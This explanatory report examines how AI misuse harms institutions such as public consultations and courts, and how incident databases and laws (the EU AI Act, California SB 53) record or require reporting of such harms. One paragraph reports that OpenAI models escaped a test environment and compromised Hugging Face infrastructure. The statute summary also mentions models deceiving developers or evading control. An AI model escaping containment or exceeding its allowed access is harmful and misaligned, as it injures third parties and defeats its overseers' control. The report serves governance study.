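# Recording and Measuring Diffuse Harms to Institutions from AI Misuse

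## What a diffuse harm to an institution is

A diffuse harm spreads over many people or many events, so that each share is small or nobody can single out a victim. Courts, elections, scientific journals and public consultations can all suffer such harm when people use artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive them or flood them with material. For instance, a forged exhibit may leave both parties to a lawsuit no worse off but still give judges a reason to doubt the next exhibit. Researchers, regulators and volunteers record harms from AI in public databases, in reports that some laws require, and in schemes that score risks by severity. Events that hurt somebody are the easiest to record. Damage to an institution often has no clear event or victim, so it is hard to record and even harder to measure.

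### An invented case

An environmental agency proposes a limit on an industrial solvent in drinking water and asks the public for comments. Over sixty days, 2,000 people write in. One opponent of the limit uses a language model, a program that produces text on request, to write another 10,000 comments, each worded differently, and submits them under made-up names. The agency's staff don't notice, and they publish a summary of public opinion in which five out of every six comments come from the same person. Agencies have received large numbers of false comments in real life, but this example is invented so that its facts are not in dispute.

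Some people may find that the sender has impersonated them. A few of the 10,000 plausible names will match real residents, and a neighbour who searches the published comments could think a resident wrote one of them. If the sender had copied the names from a directory, every comment would be an impersonation. At two minutes a comment, staff need 333 hours to read the flood, which is about eight working weeks for one person or less than a week each for a team of ten. The real commenters lose attention, because each of their letters was one of 2,000 and is now one of 12,000. Since a consultation is not a vote, a single well-argued letter can outweigh a thousand others, but only if a tired reader gets to it.

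The remaining harm is to the consultation itself. The agency holds it to find out what the people affected know and think, and the published summary is now wrong about that. It would still be wrong if no name matched a real resident, if the staff could read ten times as fast, and if the agency adopted the same limit it would have adopted anyway.

### Institution, misuse and procedural integrity

An institution is a lasting body or practice with roles and rules that people rely on, such as a court, an election or peer review (in which scientists check other scientists' papers before publication). The agency and the practice of public consultation are both institutions. An institutional harm is a reduction in an institution's ability to do its job, or in people's warranted reliance on it.

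In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) also describe institutions in terms of roles, rules and the legitimacy they maintain. They argue that the way AI systems are built makes them erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and that these systems are likely to destroy civic institutions. Their argument applies even when nobody does anything wrong. Misuse is narrower. It means a person's deliberate use of AI to deceive, defraud, flood institutions or otherwise do wrong, and it excludes malfunction and ordinary use. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar of an honest letter is not misusing AI, even if thousands of residents doing the same would leave an agency with letters that all sound alike.

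Procedural integrity is the degree to which a procedure follows its own rules and its inputs are genuine. The agency in the invented case may have followed every rule. It opened the consultation on time, read everything and published a summary. But the consultation's procedural integrity still fell because 10,000 of its inputs carried the names of people who had not written them. Procedural integrity is separate from the quality of the decision, since officials can decide well or badly whether or not the record is corrupted.

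### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an auditor discovers the flood, and the agency removes the false comments and tells the public what happened. The consultation is now more trustworthy than before, but the news may persuade many residents that most comments are fake and that commenting is pointless. If nobody discovers the flood, residents go on trusting the consultation, and a survey of their trust would not reveal that five-sixths of the comments are false.

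A fall in trust is therefore a harm only when the trust was warranted. If an agency's staff have thrown comments away unread for years, a resident who learns of this and stops trusting its consultations loses nothing of value and saves the time spent writing letters. But a resident who stops trusting a sound consultation gives up a real means of influence, and the agency loses whatever that resident knew.

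Trust in one part of an agency's work needs separate treatment from trust in another. People who think too well of the agency may obey its notices to boil their water, and some may fall ill if they grow cynical and ignore them. The illness is a harm, but it does little to show that misplaced trust is useful, because those people were right to trust the notices, whatever they should have thought of the consultation. Where trust falls because an institution has decayed, the decay is the harm and the lower trust is an accurate response to it, so an analyst who records both as separate losses counts much of the same damage twice.

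### Private, public and accumulative harms

Baleshta, Stark and a colleague (2024) say that most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. They base their account on the work of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Others* (1984) is the first of four volumes on what the criminal law may forbid.

The account rests on Feinberg's definition of an interest in *Harm and Self-Interest*. A person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it and so stand to gain or lose depending on its condition, and someone harms that person by invading the interest. Wanting an outcome is not enough, since football fans who have placed no bet may long for a victory without having a stake in it. By the same reasoning, a stranger abroad who is disgusted to read about the flooded consultation has not been harmed, while a resident who drinks the water has a stake in the agency hearing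 from real people.

The setback must also be wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives two examples of setbacks that are not wrongful, losing a professional tennis competition and losing out to a rival trader's better product. If 10,000 actual opponents of the limit had written, the real commenters who supported it would have made up just as small a share of the comments but would have had no ground for complaint, so it is the false authorship that wrongs them.

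Feinberg's harm principle covered damage to institutions from the start. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, quotes a version in which lawmakers always have a fitting reason to use coercion when it is needed to protect others from harm, whether "private or public". Private harm falls on particular people, while public harm impairs practices and institutions that serve the public.

This idea risks making any change to an institution look like an injury. Feinberg discussed the problem in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter from an earlier book, where he considered the English judge Patrick Devlin's view that society may use the law to protect its shared morality just as it protects its political institutions. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that a society may need some shared morality without needing the one it happens to have. Feinberg added that political institutions have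 known and permitted ways of changing, such as amendments and elections, and that "subversion" properly covers only illegitimate methods, such as bribery and intimidation. By the same test, legislators who vote to replace open comments with a panel of citizens change the consultation lawfully, whether or not they improve it, while the sender of the 10,000 comments changed it by fraud.

Feinberg's account of accumulative harm deals with a different problem, which Kernohan restates in *Rights against Polluters* as harm to a person that many people's actions bring about, when no single person's action would be sufficient to cause it. For example, exhaust from many cars can build up to an unhealthy level even though no one car emits enough to hurt anybody. Kernohan notes that pollution is often a public harm as well. Tax evasion is similar. Green (2017), in *Tax Evasion as crime*, calls its harms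 highly diffuse, significant only in the aggregate and hard to identify with any certainty.

The flood of comments is not strictly an accumulative harm, because one person sent all of it and that was enough to spoil the consultation. Without a language model, writing 10,000 differently worded letters would have taken either a great deal of one person's time or a crowd of writers, each of whose letters would have changed nothing alone. Harm to the wider practice of public consultation does fit Feinberg's definition. One spoiled consultation will not ruin the practice, but if several hundred people each spoil one, officials in many agencies may stop reading comments carefully and residents may stop writing them, though no sender did enough to cause that alone.

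Philosophers disagree about how to judge the separate contributions in such cases. Kagan (2011) argues that there must be a threshold somewhere, so each act has some chance of triggering the harm. Critics reply that some harms worsen in steps too small for anyone to perceive. Both patterns could occur in consultations. If an agency hires outside readers once it has 5,000 comments, crossing that threshold produces a dated contract. An official who slowly loses interest in public comments crosses no obvious threshold and leaves much less to record.

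### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha 2021) sorts harms from AI by whose interest they set back, building on Feinberg's idea of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm sets back an interest held by society that goes beyond the sum of individual interests.

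Her example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour whom it discriminates against suffers individual harm, and all the people in that position together suffer collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. The integrity of courts similarly matters to people who never set foot in one.

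Applied to the invented case, the two sets of distinctions give the following result.

| Who or what | Loss | Private or public | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident whose name matches a false one | Neighbours may credit them with a view they do not hold | Private | Individual |
| Agency staff | 333 hours of reading | Private, with a public cost in salaries | Collective |
| The 2,000 real commenters | A smaller share of the readers' attention | Private, and slight for each | Collective |
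| The consultation | A false picture of what affected people think | Public | Societal |

The last row raises a question on which the two accounts disagree. For Feinberg, a harm requires someone with a stake, and a consultation has no stake in anything, so "harming" it is shorthand for damaging something in which many people have an interest. Smuha holds that the societal interest is distinct from the sum of those people's interests. An analyst who treats the harm as a sum of individual losses would ask residents what each of them lost and find a very small total. An analyst who follows Smuha would examine the consultation itself and find that five-sixths of the comments are false. The second method gets closer to what went wrong, and a follower of Feinberg could accept it too, since residents can have a stake in something without knowing its condition.

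### Three difficulties

When a harm has no single victim, there is often nobody to complain. Smuha describes a knowledge gap problem, in which people do not know that a system has harmed them or cannot prove it, and a threshold problem, in which they know but find the harm too small to be worth challenging. A real commenter in the invented case faces both. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the companies that provide and deploy AI systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from affected individuals. In the invented case, the affected individuals have noticed nothing, and most of the supposed authors do not exist.

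When a harm has no single event, the person recording it has no natural unit to count. Sidhu and colleagues list these open problems: when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that spreads across many people or many deployments of one model. The flood could defensibly be recorded as one campaign or as 10,000 false submissions. Slower damage is even harder to record. According to Smuha, societal harm tends to appear late and to come from widespread or repeated conduct by many actors. If residents write fewer comments three years after a series of such floods, the person recording the decline cannot give it a date or easily say who caused it.

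The loss may also be impossible to observe directly, which is why some classification schemes call such harms "intangible". Anyone can count staff hours, but seeing what the agency failed to learn would require a comparison with the consultation that would have taken place without the flood. Smuha concedes that oil spills are easier to measure than damage to the rule of law, but proposes breaking abstract interests down into concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. For the consultation, the elements might include the share of comments that come from real people, the hours lost, and the number of points in the agency's summary that trace back to a genuine letter. An auditor could count all of these, but would have to decide how much weight to give each when judging the consultation as a whole.

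## How an event enters an incident database

For most institutions, no auditor makes such a count. The closest thing to a public record is a few incident databases, which people and programs fill mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers and sorts news automatically. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is independent and also accepts submissions from the public.

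*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Losses compound across the filters. If each filter let through half the events that reached it, only one event in 64 would enter the database. If each let through nine in ten, about half would.

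### Noticing and reporting the harm

In the invented case the agency's staff notice nothing, so no database would record the flood of comments. Suppose instead that a graduate student downloads the comments a year later and sees that thousands of them make the same points in the same order. She looks up fifty of the commenters and finds that most do not exist.

So far she has found a fraud, but not yet an AI incident. If she cannot show that a language model wrote the comments, a newspaper may still run a story about the fake names, but an AI incident database would have no reason to include the case. The damage to the consultation is the same whether or not a model wrote them. The agency might be able to find out from its server logs, if it kept them, but it may be reluctant to investigate a summary it published itself.

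A newspaper also needs an event to report. The student's discovery offers one, with a date, an unknown culprit and an embarrassed agency. If officials in twenty agencies have gradually stopped reading comments carefully, there is no particular day on which a newspaper would report it.

Events in court leave better records. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to treat a citation invented by an AI tool as an incident once it enters consequential legal work, such as a court filing. If a lawyer catches it in a private draft, it normally does not qualify. A filing has a date, a case name and a responsible lawyer, so later reports can easily include most of what an entry needs. Atherton and McGregor class this example as a system failure, not misuse, but a deliberately forged exhibit would leave similar records if someone exposed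 it.

### Submission and scraping

The AI Incident Database asks people who are unsure about an event to submit it anyway, but only 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Most contributors send in suitable articles they come across in their ordinary reading, although some also set up keyword alerts or search actively.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told the researchers about searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Such habits can affect the totals. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from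 sound recordings, and the researchers note that this focus may reflect the interests of the few editors who submitted many of the reports. This group could easily miss a small-town newspaper's story about the flood.

The monitor relies on news data and language models rather than volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". A small language model processes the summary of each AI-related event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If two of its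 three articles are labelled as hazards, the event is too. About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day, and the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number classified as incidents or hazards.

The first of these steps can miss institutional harm. A short summary of the flood might mention a public consultation, false names and a chemical limit, but no injury or financial loss, and the small model could classify it as ordinary local politics. Yet the monitor includes material that describes no event. An OECD entry of 1 December 2026 covers a general warning from Denmark's central bank that AI increases cyber risks and market vulnerabilities in finance. The entry's harm types include "Public interest", and the monitor's automatic explanation is that AI could plausibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

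### Three definitions of an AI incident

*Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AI Incident Database's slides for a May 2026 workshop, explains the choice of the word "incident". It rejects "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those words do not cover intended harms, and "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" because they are "not event-y". An "incident" can therefore include misuse, but it must have happened at a particular time and place.

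Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and the definitions in recent laws are narrower than the ones databases use. The table compares the definitions from Atherton and McGregor, the OECD and AIAAIC, and shows how each applies to the invented case. The AIAAIC definition is as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues.

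| | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An event or traceable episode | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | A "sudden" event that becomes public and is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| What it harms | "People, property, or the environment" | Health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment | Not specified |
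| Harm that has not occurred | A near harm is an incident; a general risk is an "issue" | A hazard | Potential harm is enough |
| A newspaper exposes the flood and its AI origin | Incident | Depends on the reading of "communities" and of rights | Probably an incident |
| Officials in many agencies slowly stop reading comments with care | An issue at most | The wording could cover it, but the monitor needs a news event | Not an incident, because nothing is sudden |

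Read literally, the AI Incident Database's short definition covers only harm to people, property or the environment, so it leaves out harm to a consultation. Atherton and McGregor's fuller account of harm includes "institutional or political harm", and they accept a public institution or a social system as the harmed party. An editor then asks whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether the harm or credible near harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials.

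The exposed flood of false comments meets the criteria for an incident. It comes closest to failing on causation, because the editor must ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without AI. It probably would not have, since staff would have spotted identical letters at once if the sender had pasted one letter 10,000 times. If staff had caught the false comments before publishing their summary, an editor could still record a near harm, because people outside the AI system would have stopped a harm that was well under way.

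The OECD's list names rights and critical infrastructure but no other institutions. The infrastructure clause does not cover a consultation about drinking water, because the consultation is not the water supply. The flood of comments may have breached residents' right to take part, if the law gives them one, and the sender may have violated the rights of anyone whose name appeared on a false comment. Otherwise, the event qualifies only if it harmed "communities". The OECD's methodology page gives no test for that, so the decision could depend on how a language model applies that word.

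Ten thousand comments that arrive overnight would meet the suddenness requirement in AIAAIC's definition, but the same comments spread evenly over sixty days would not, though they would do the same damage to the agency's summary. In practice, the newspaper's exposure of the comments would be sudden enough to qualify. AIAAIC also collects "controversies", so a public row about the consultation might be included even if the comments themselves were not.

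The OECD's wording leaves the most room for slow harms, because a "circumstance" need not begin on a particular day. But its monitor starts from clusters of news articles, which largely removes that advantage. A gradual loss of care among officials would enter only after something such as a watchdog's report made it news, and the entry would carry the date of the coverage.

### One incident or 10,000

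Atherton and McGregor let editors record a coordinated campaign as one incident when a source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Part of the campaign can also have its own entry if, for instance, it has a date, victim or consequence that is useful to record separately. They warn editors against adding entries just to have one for every post or target.

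Under these rules, the flood of 10,000 false comments is one incident. It might become two if the sender had signed one comment with the name of a retired chemist and the agency had quoted it as expert opinion, because the chemist would be a separate victim with a separate story. Counting this way helps people who search the database for different kinds of event, but it means that a flood of 10,000 comments adds no more to the total than a flood of 200.

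If the agency later sues the sender or a legislature holds a hearing, editors add the new articles to the existing entry instead of creating a new incident. A repeated failure becomes a new incident when it is a distinct event, and editors may mark it as a "variant" if it involves the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. For example, if the same person floods another agency a year later, the second flood is a variant when reports show that the person used the same model both times. If nobody knows which model wrote one of the floods, Atherton and McGregor think a looser "related incident" link is usually safer. Editors can also give repeated events separate full entries when merging them would hide differences in actors, places or official responses.

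The OECD's incident monitor uses software to match new events with those already in its collection. It converts each new event's summary into a list of numbers and finds the ten nearest existing summaries by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The monitor then uses a language model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to misclassify later ones as separate events. If a local paper exposes a flood of AI-generated messages in March, a national paper investigates in May and a court convicts the sender in December, the same flood could produce three entries.

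Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this matters for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicide or self-harm. A search of the OECD monitor for 2025 returned 77 matching entries from the United States. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives", which are stories about a general pattern, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, held only 12 matching entries for that year, but the researchers' software estimated that these described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them in two composite entries.

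The number of entries in a database can be far above or far below the number of harmful events. Comparing totals across databases is also unreliable. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The gap comes partly from the OECD's wider search and partly from splitting single stories into several entries.

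### Systemic harms and uncertain cases

The editors of the AI Incident Database have changed how they treat harms without a clear event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews their experience with more than 750 incidents. One of their hardest cases was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not tell when officials had started using the algorithm in their decisions, or when to consider the harm over, since many children had gone into foster care. They could treat the scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate incident.

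Influence campaigns posed a similar problem. A deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) that targeted Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had enough coverage for its own entry. Other entries cover whole campaigns, such as Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, because journalists had merged many falsehoods into one long-running story and left out the details that would distinguish them.

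Paeth and colleagues chose to include cases where harm emerges across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them, accepting that these cases would be hard to compare with others. Their example was a report that YouTube had recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. It was unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors saw a danger to society if polarised political discourse is itself a harm.

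The current guide is stricter. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify as issues both studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events and "diffuse recurring concern" about synthetic political material. Under these rules, an editor today might well classify the YouTube report as an issue. Issues stay in the database, but a researcher who counts only incidents will miss them. Editors can still record damage to institutions if they can link it to a particular event. They can tag "judicial integrity" as the harmed party in a case about false citations, and "epistemic integrity" when deception impairs an institution's ability to learn from reliable information. The second tag fits the flooded consultation well.

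The facts of an event can also be uncertain. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, so some doubt about causes will remain however much companies disclose. In 2024 the database's core editing method did not explicitly address this doubt and left it to the researchers who later labelled the entries. Under the current guide, editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly", attribute disputed claims to a source, and explain difficult choices in a note. The output of a detection tool alone may not justify stating that AI produced something. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to reclassify the entry or remove it from the incident collection.

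This caution protects people from false accusations, but it makes harm to institutions especially hard to record when the deception is skilled. A competent sender leaves no sign of AI except the text itself, so the student's only evidence may be a detector's score and a list of people who could not be found.

### What news-based collection favours

Mengesha and colleagues judge that the harms most likely to enter a database are acute, dramatic, clearly related to AI, and suffered by vocal, English-speaking individuals. Their examples include a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. As an example of the least likely kind, they describe a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not spoken. The model penalises people in certain postcodes for years, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender replaces it before anyone has identified the pattern.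 These examples illustrate the researchers' reasoning and are not based on measured rates of inclusion.

Richards and colleagues reach a similar view from how the AI Incident Database gets its reports. News outlets prefer surprising or controversial events, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of published stories, almost all in English. Atherton and McGregor accept the criticism and warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and under-represents harm that occurs inside private organisations or "as ordinary administration". Careless reading of public comments would be an example of such administration.

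*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. It gives most of them one label for harm to individuals and nearly all of them one for harm to society. Sexualisation was the most common individual harm, with 316 incidents. The paper cautions that this reflects what surfaces in public reporting. Dependency on a chatbot, for instance, builds up in private and seldom produces an event a journalist could report.

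Coders could label an incident's harm to society as "Erosion of trust in public information", but they gave that label to none of the 1,331 incidents. This is weak evidence that such harm was absent, because each incident could carry only one label for harm to society. A case that spread abusive images and also damaged trust would have counted only as toxic content. The incidents also came from stories about children, which are unlikely to report damage to public information. The coders did record harm to an institution where it had an obvious victim. They chose "erosion of due process" when a weapons detector at an American school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun and police handcuffed the student.

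Nobody has a full list of AI harms to compare the databases with. The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. The OECD monitor had three individual cases left for 2025, while the study estimated that there were about four million harmful conversations in the United States that year, based on figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users, which may be badly wrong. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the monitor would have recorded fewer than one case in ten thousand.

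Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reporting, and that measuring them requires both surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. An agency could similarly survey a random sample of the commenters in a consultation, writing to ask whether they had sent the comments that bear their names.

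## Which institutional harms the law recognizes and requires to be reported

Incident databases depend on volunteers and news stories, whereas a law can require a company to report what it knows. Most AI reporting laws are concerned first with death, injury and property damage. But long before AI, American courts accepted, without counting victims, that a fraud can injure an institution as well as a person.

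### Fraud on a court

In *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with an article whose named author had not written it. In 1926 Hartford was struggling to patent a machine that fed molten glass into moulds. Its officials and lawyers prepared an article praising the method, got William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it, and published it in a trade journal. They then submitted it to the Patent Office, which granted the patent. Hartford sued Hazel-Atlas for infringement and lost, but in 1932 an appeals court quoted the article at length and ruled for Hartford. Hazel-Atlas paid $1 million to settle, and Hartford later paid Clarke $8,000 in cash.

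Conclusive proof came out in 1941, during a separate antitrust trial. The appeals court refused to reopen its judgment because it thought that Hazel-Atlas should have uncovered the fraud sooner, that the article had not been the main basis for the 1932 decision, and that it was too late to act. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the fraud was more than an injury to one litigant and called it "a wrong against the institutions set up to protect and safeguard the public".

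If Hazel-Atlas had been the only victim, it might have lost because it acted too slowly, and the judges might have had to work out how much the article had swayed their predecessors. Black thought nobody could do that accurately and saw no need to try. Hartford had worked hard to get the article before the judges, so it could not claim that the article had made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the article was true, because Hartford should have presented it openly as its own brief. By the same reasoning, the fake comments in the invented case would still wrong the consultation even if every claim they made about the solvent were correct.

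The Supreme Court told the appeals court to set aside its judgment and denied Hartford any relief for the infringement. It could not cancel the patent, because only a direct action by the government could do that. The ruling was also limited by its facts. Black distinguished Hartford's planned scheme from a case in which a witness may have committed perjury, and Hartford had admitted most of the facts. Four of the nine justices dissented and would have sent the question of fraud to the trial court, so that the parties could call and cross-examine witnesses. The majority decided a companion case, *Shawkee Manufacturing Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), the same way.

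A court can therefore repair an institutional harm without measuring it, if someone can identify a culprit, a false document and a decision to undo. All three may be missing when officials gradually stop reading comments carefully. The remedy for Hartford's fraud also came late. Nobody had a duty to report the fraud, and it took fifteen years to come out in full.

### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

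The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates such a duty for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and assisting judges, and systems that are safety parts of certain regulated products. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
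- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's list of serious incidents does not mention institutions. Under Article 73, the provider (usually the system's developer) must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights about incidents involving those rights. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to publish the reports.

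Companies were due to start reporting in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it can have little effect until the rules that make a system "high-risk" apply.

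### The rights clause

Institutional harm is most likely to be reportable under the clause on fundamental rights. Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, refers to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The Charter includes the rights to vote in certain elections and to a fair trial. An AI system that wrongly removed thousands of people from an electoral roll could breach an obligation that protects the right to vote, and the provider might have to report it even though nobody was hurt.

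The clause also omits the word "serious", which appears in the other three, so it could be read to cover every breach, however small. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, to spare authorities reports that call for no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. All three harm a group whose members an investigator could in principle identify. In Smuha's terms these are collective harms, and the draft gives no example of a purely societal harm.

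The draft names "the functioning of democratic institutions" as an example of a collective interest that a "widespread infringement" can harm. Such an infringement must affect people in several member states and, according to the Commission, must also be a serious incident in its own right. The provider has two days to report it. Harm to democratic institutions can therefore shorten the deadline for an incident that was already reportable, but cannot make an incident reportable.

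Some institutional harm might instead be reportable under the infrastructure clause. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it might threaten a core function of the state, and the loss or corruption of civil registries is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. If an AI system that managed a population register overwrote the register's entries and there was no backup, the provider might have to report within two days. This harm is much easier to establish than a loss of trust in the registry office, because somebody can inspect the records.

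Misuse fits the Act's definition poorly. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. A language model that writes 10,000 persuasive letters on request has done neither. The draft covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. The harm must also be one that probably would not have occurred without the incident. That test is easier to apply to a rejected job application than to a decline in the number of letters an agency receives.

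Article 73 requires providers of some high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft gives the example of an AI system that rations electricity by a proxy for household income and so cuts off poor areas more often. The provider would report the discrimination under the AI Act and the power cuts under the other laws.

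### General-purpose models and "society as a whole"

The letters in the invented case came from a general-purpose language model, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable of these. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Article 3's definition of systemic risk includes actual or foreseeable harm to health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread at scale.

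The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply, develops this wording. Companies that sign it must consider risks to democratic processes when they list possible systemic risks. They must also assess "harmful manipulation", the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Someone who deceives an agency with thousands of false letters is at least attempting such manipulation.

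But the code's reporting rules go back to a list of harms much like the one for high-risk systems.

| Harm | High-risk systems, under Article 73 | General-purpose models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |
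| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Harm to society as a whole | No category | No category |

A company must therefore ask in advance whether its model could damage democratic processes, but need not report such damage when it happens unless it also fits another row. The code suits misuse better than the draft guidance on high-risk systems does, because the code applies whenever a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to the harm. A company's report should describe how any safeguards failed or were circumvented, along with the victim or "affected group". The report can give approximate dates if the exact ones are unclear, which would help with slow harms if those were reportable.

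The code also lists sources where companies can look for incidents that their own systems miss, including media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A company that relies on these sources will tend to miss the same harms the databases miss.

The clearest recent case occurred in July 2026 and had an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) consider the event reportable under the Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,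 2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report. Two of them, the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

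Only the last kind could plausibly cover damage to an institution, but the statute sets high thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

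SB 53's threshold applies to a "single incident", so smaller losses from separate incidents can't be added together to reach it. If forty unconnected fraudsters each used a model to steal $30 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, but none of the thefts would reach the threshold. If one model carried out all forty thefts without supervision as part of one operation, a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident. Database editors also have to choose between recording one campaign and many events, but their choice only changes a total, while under SB 53 it can determine whether there is a duty to report.

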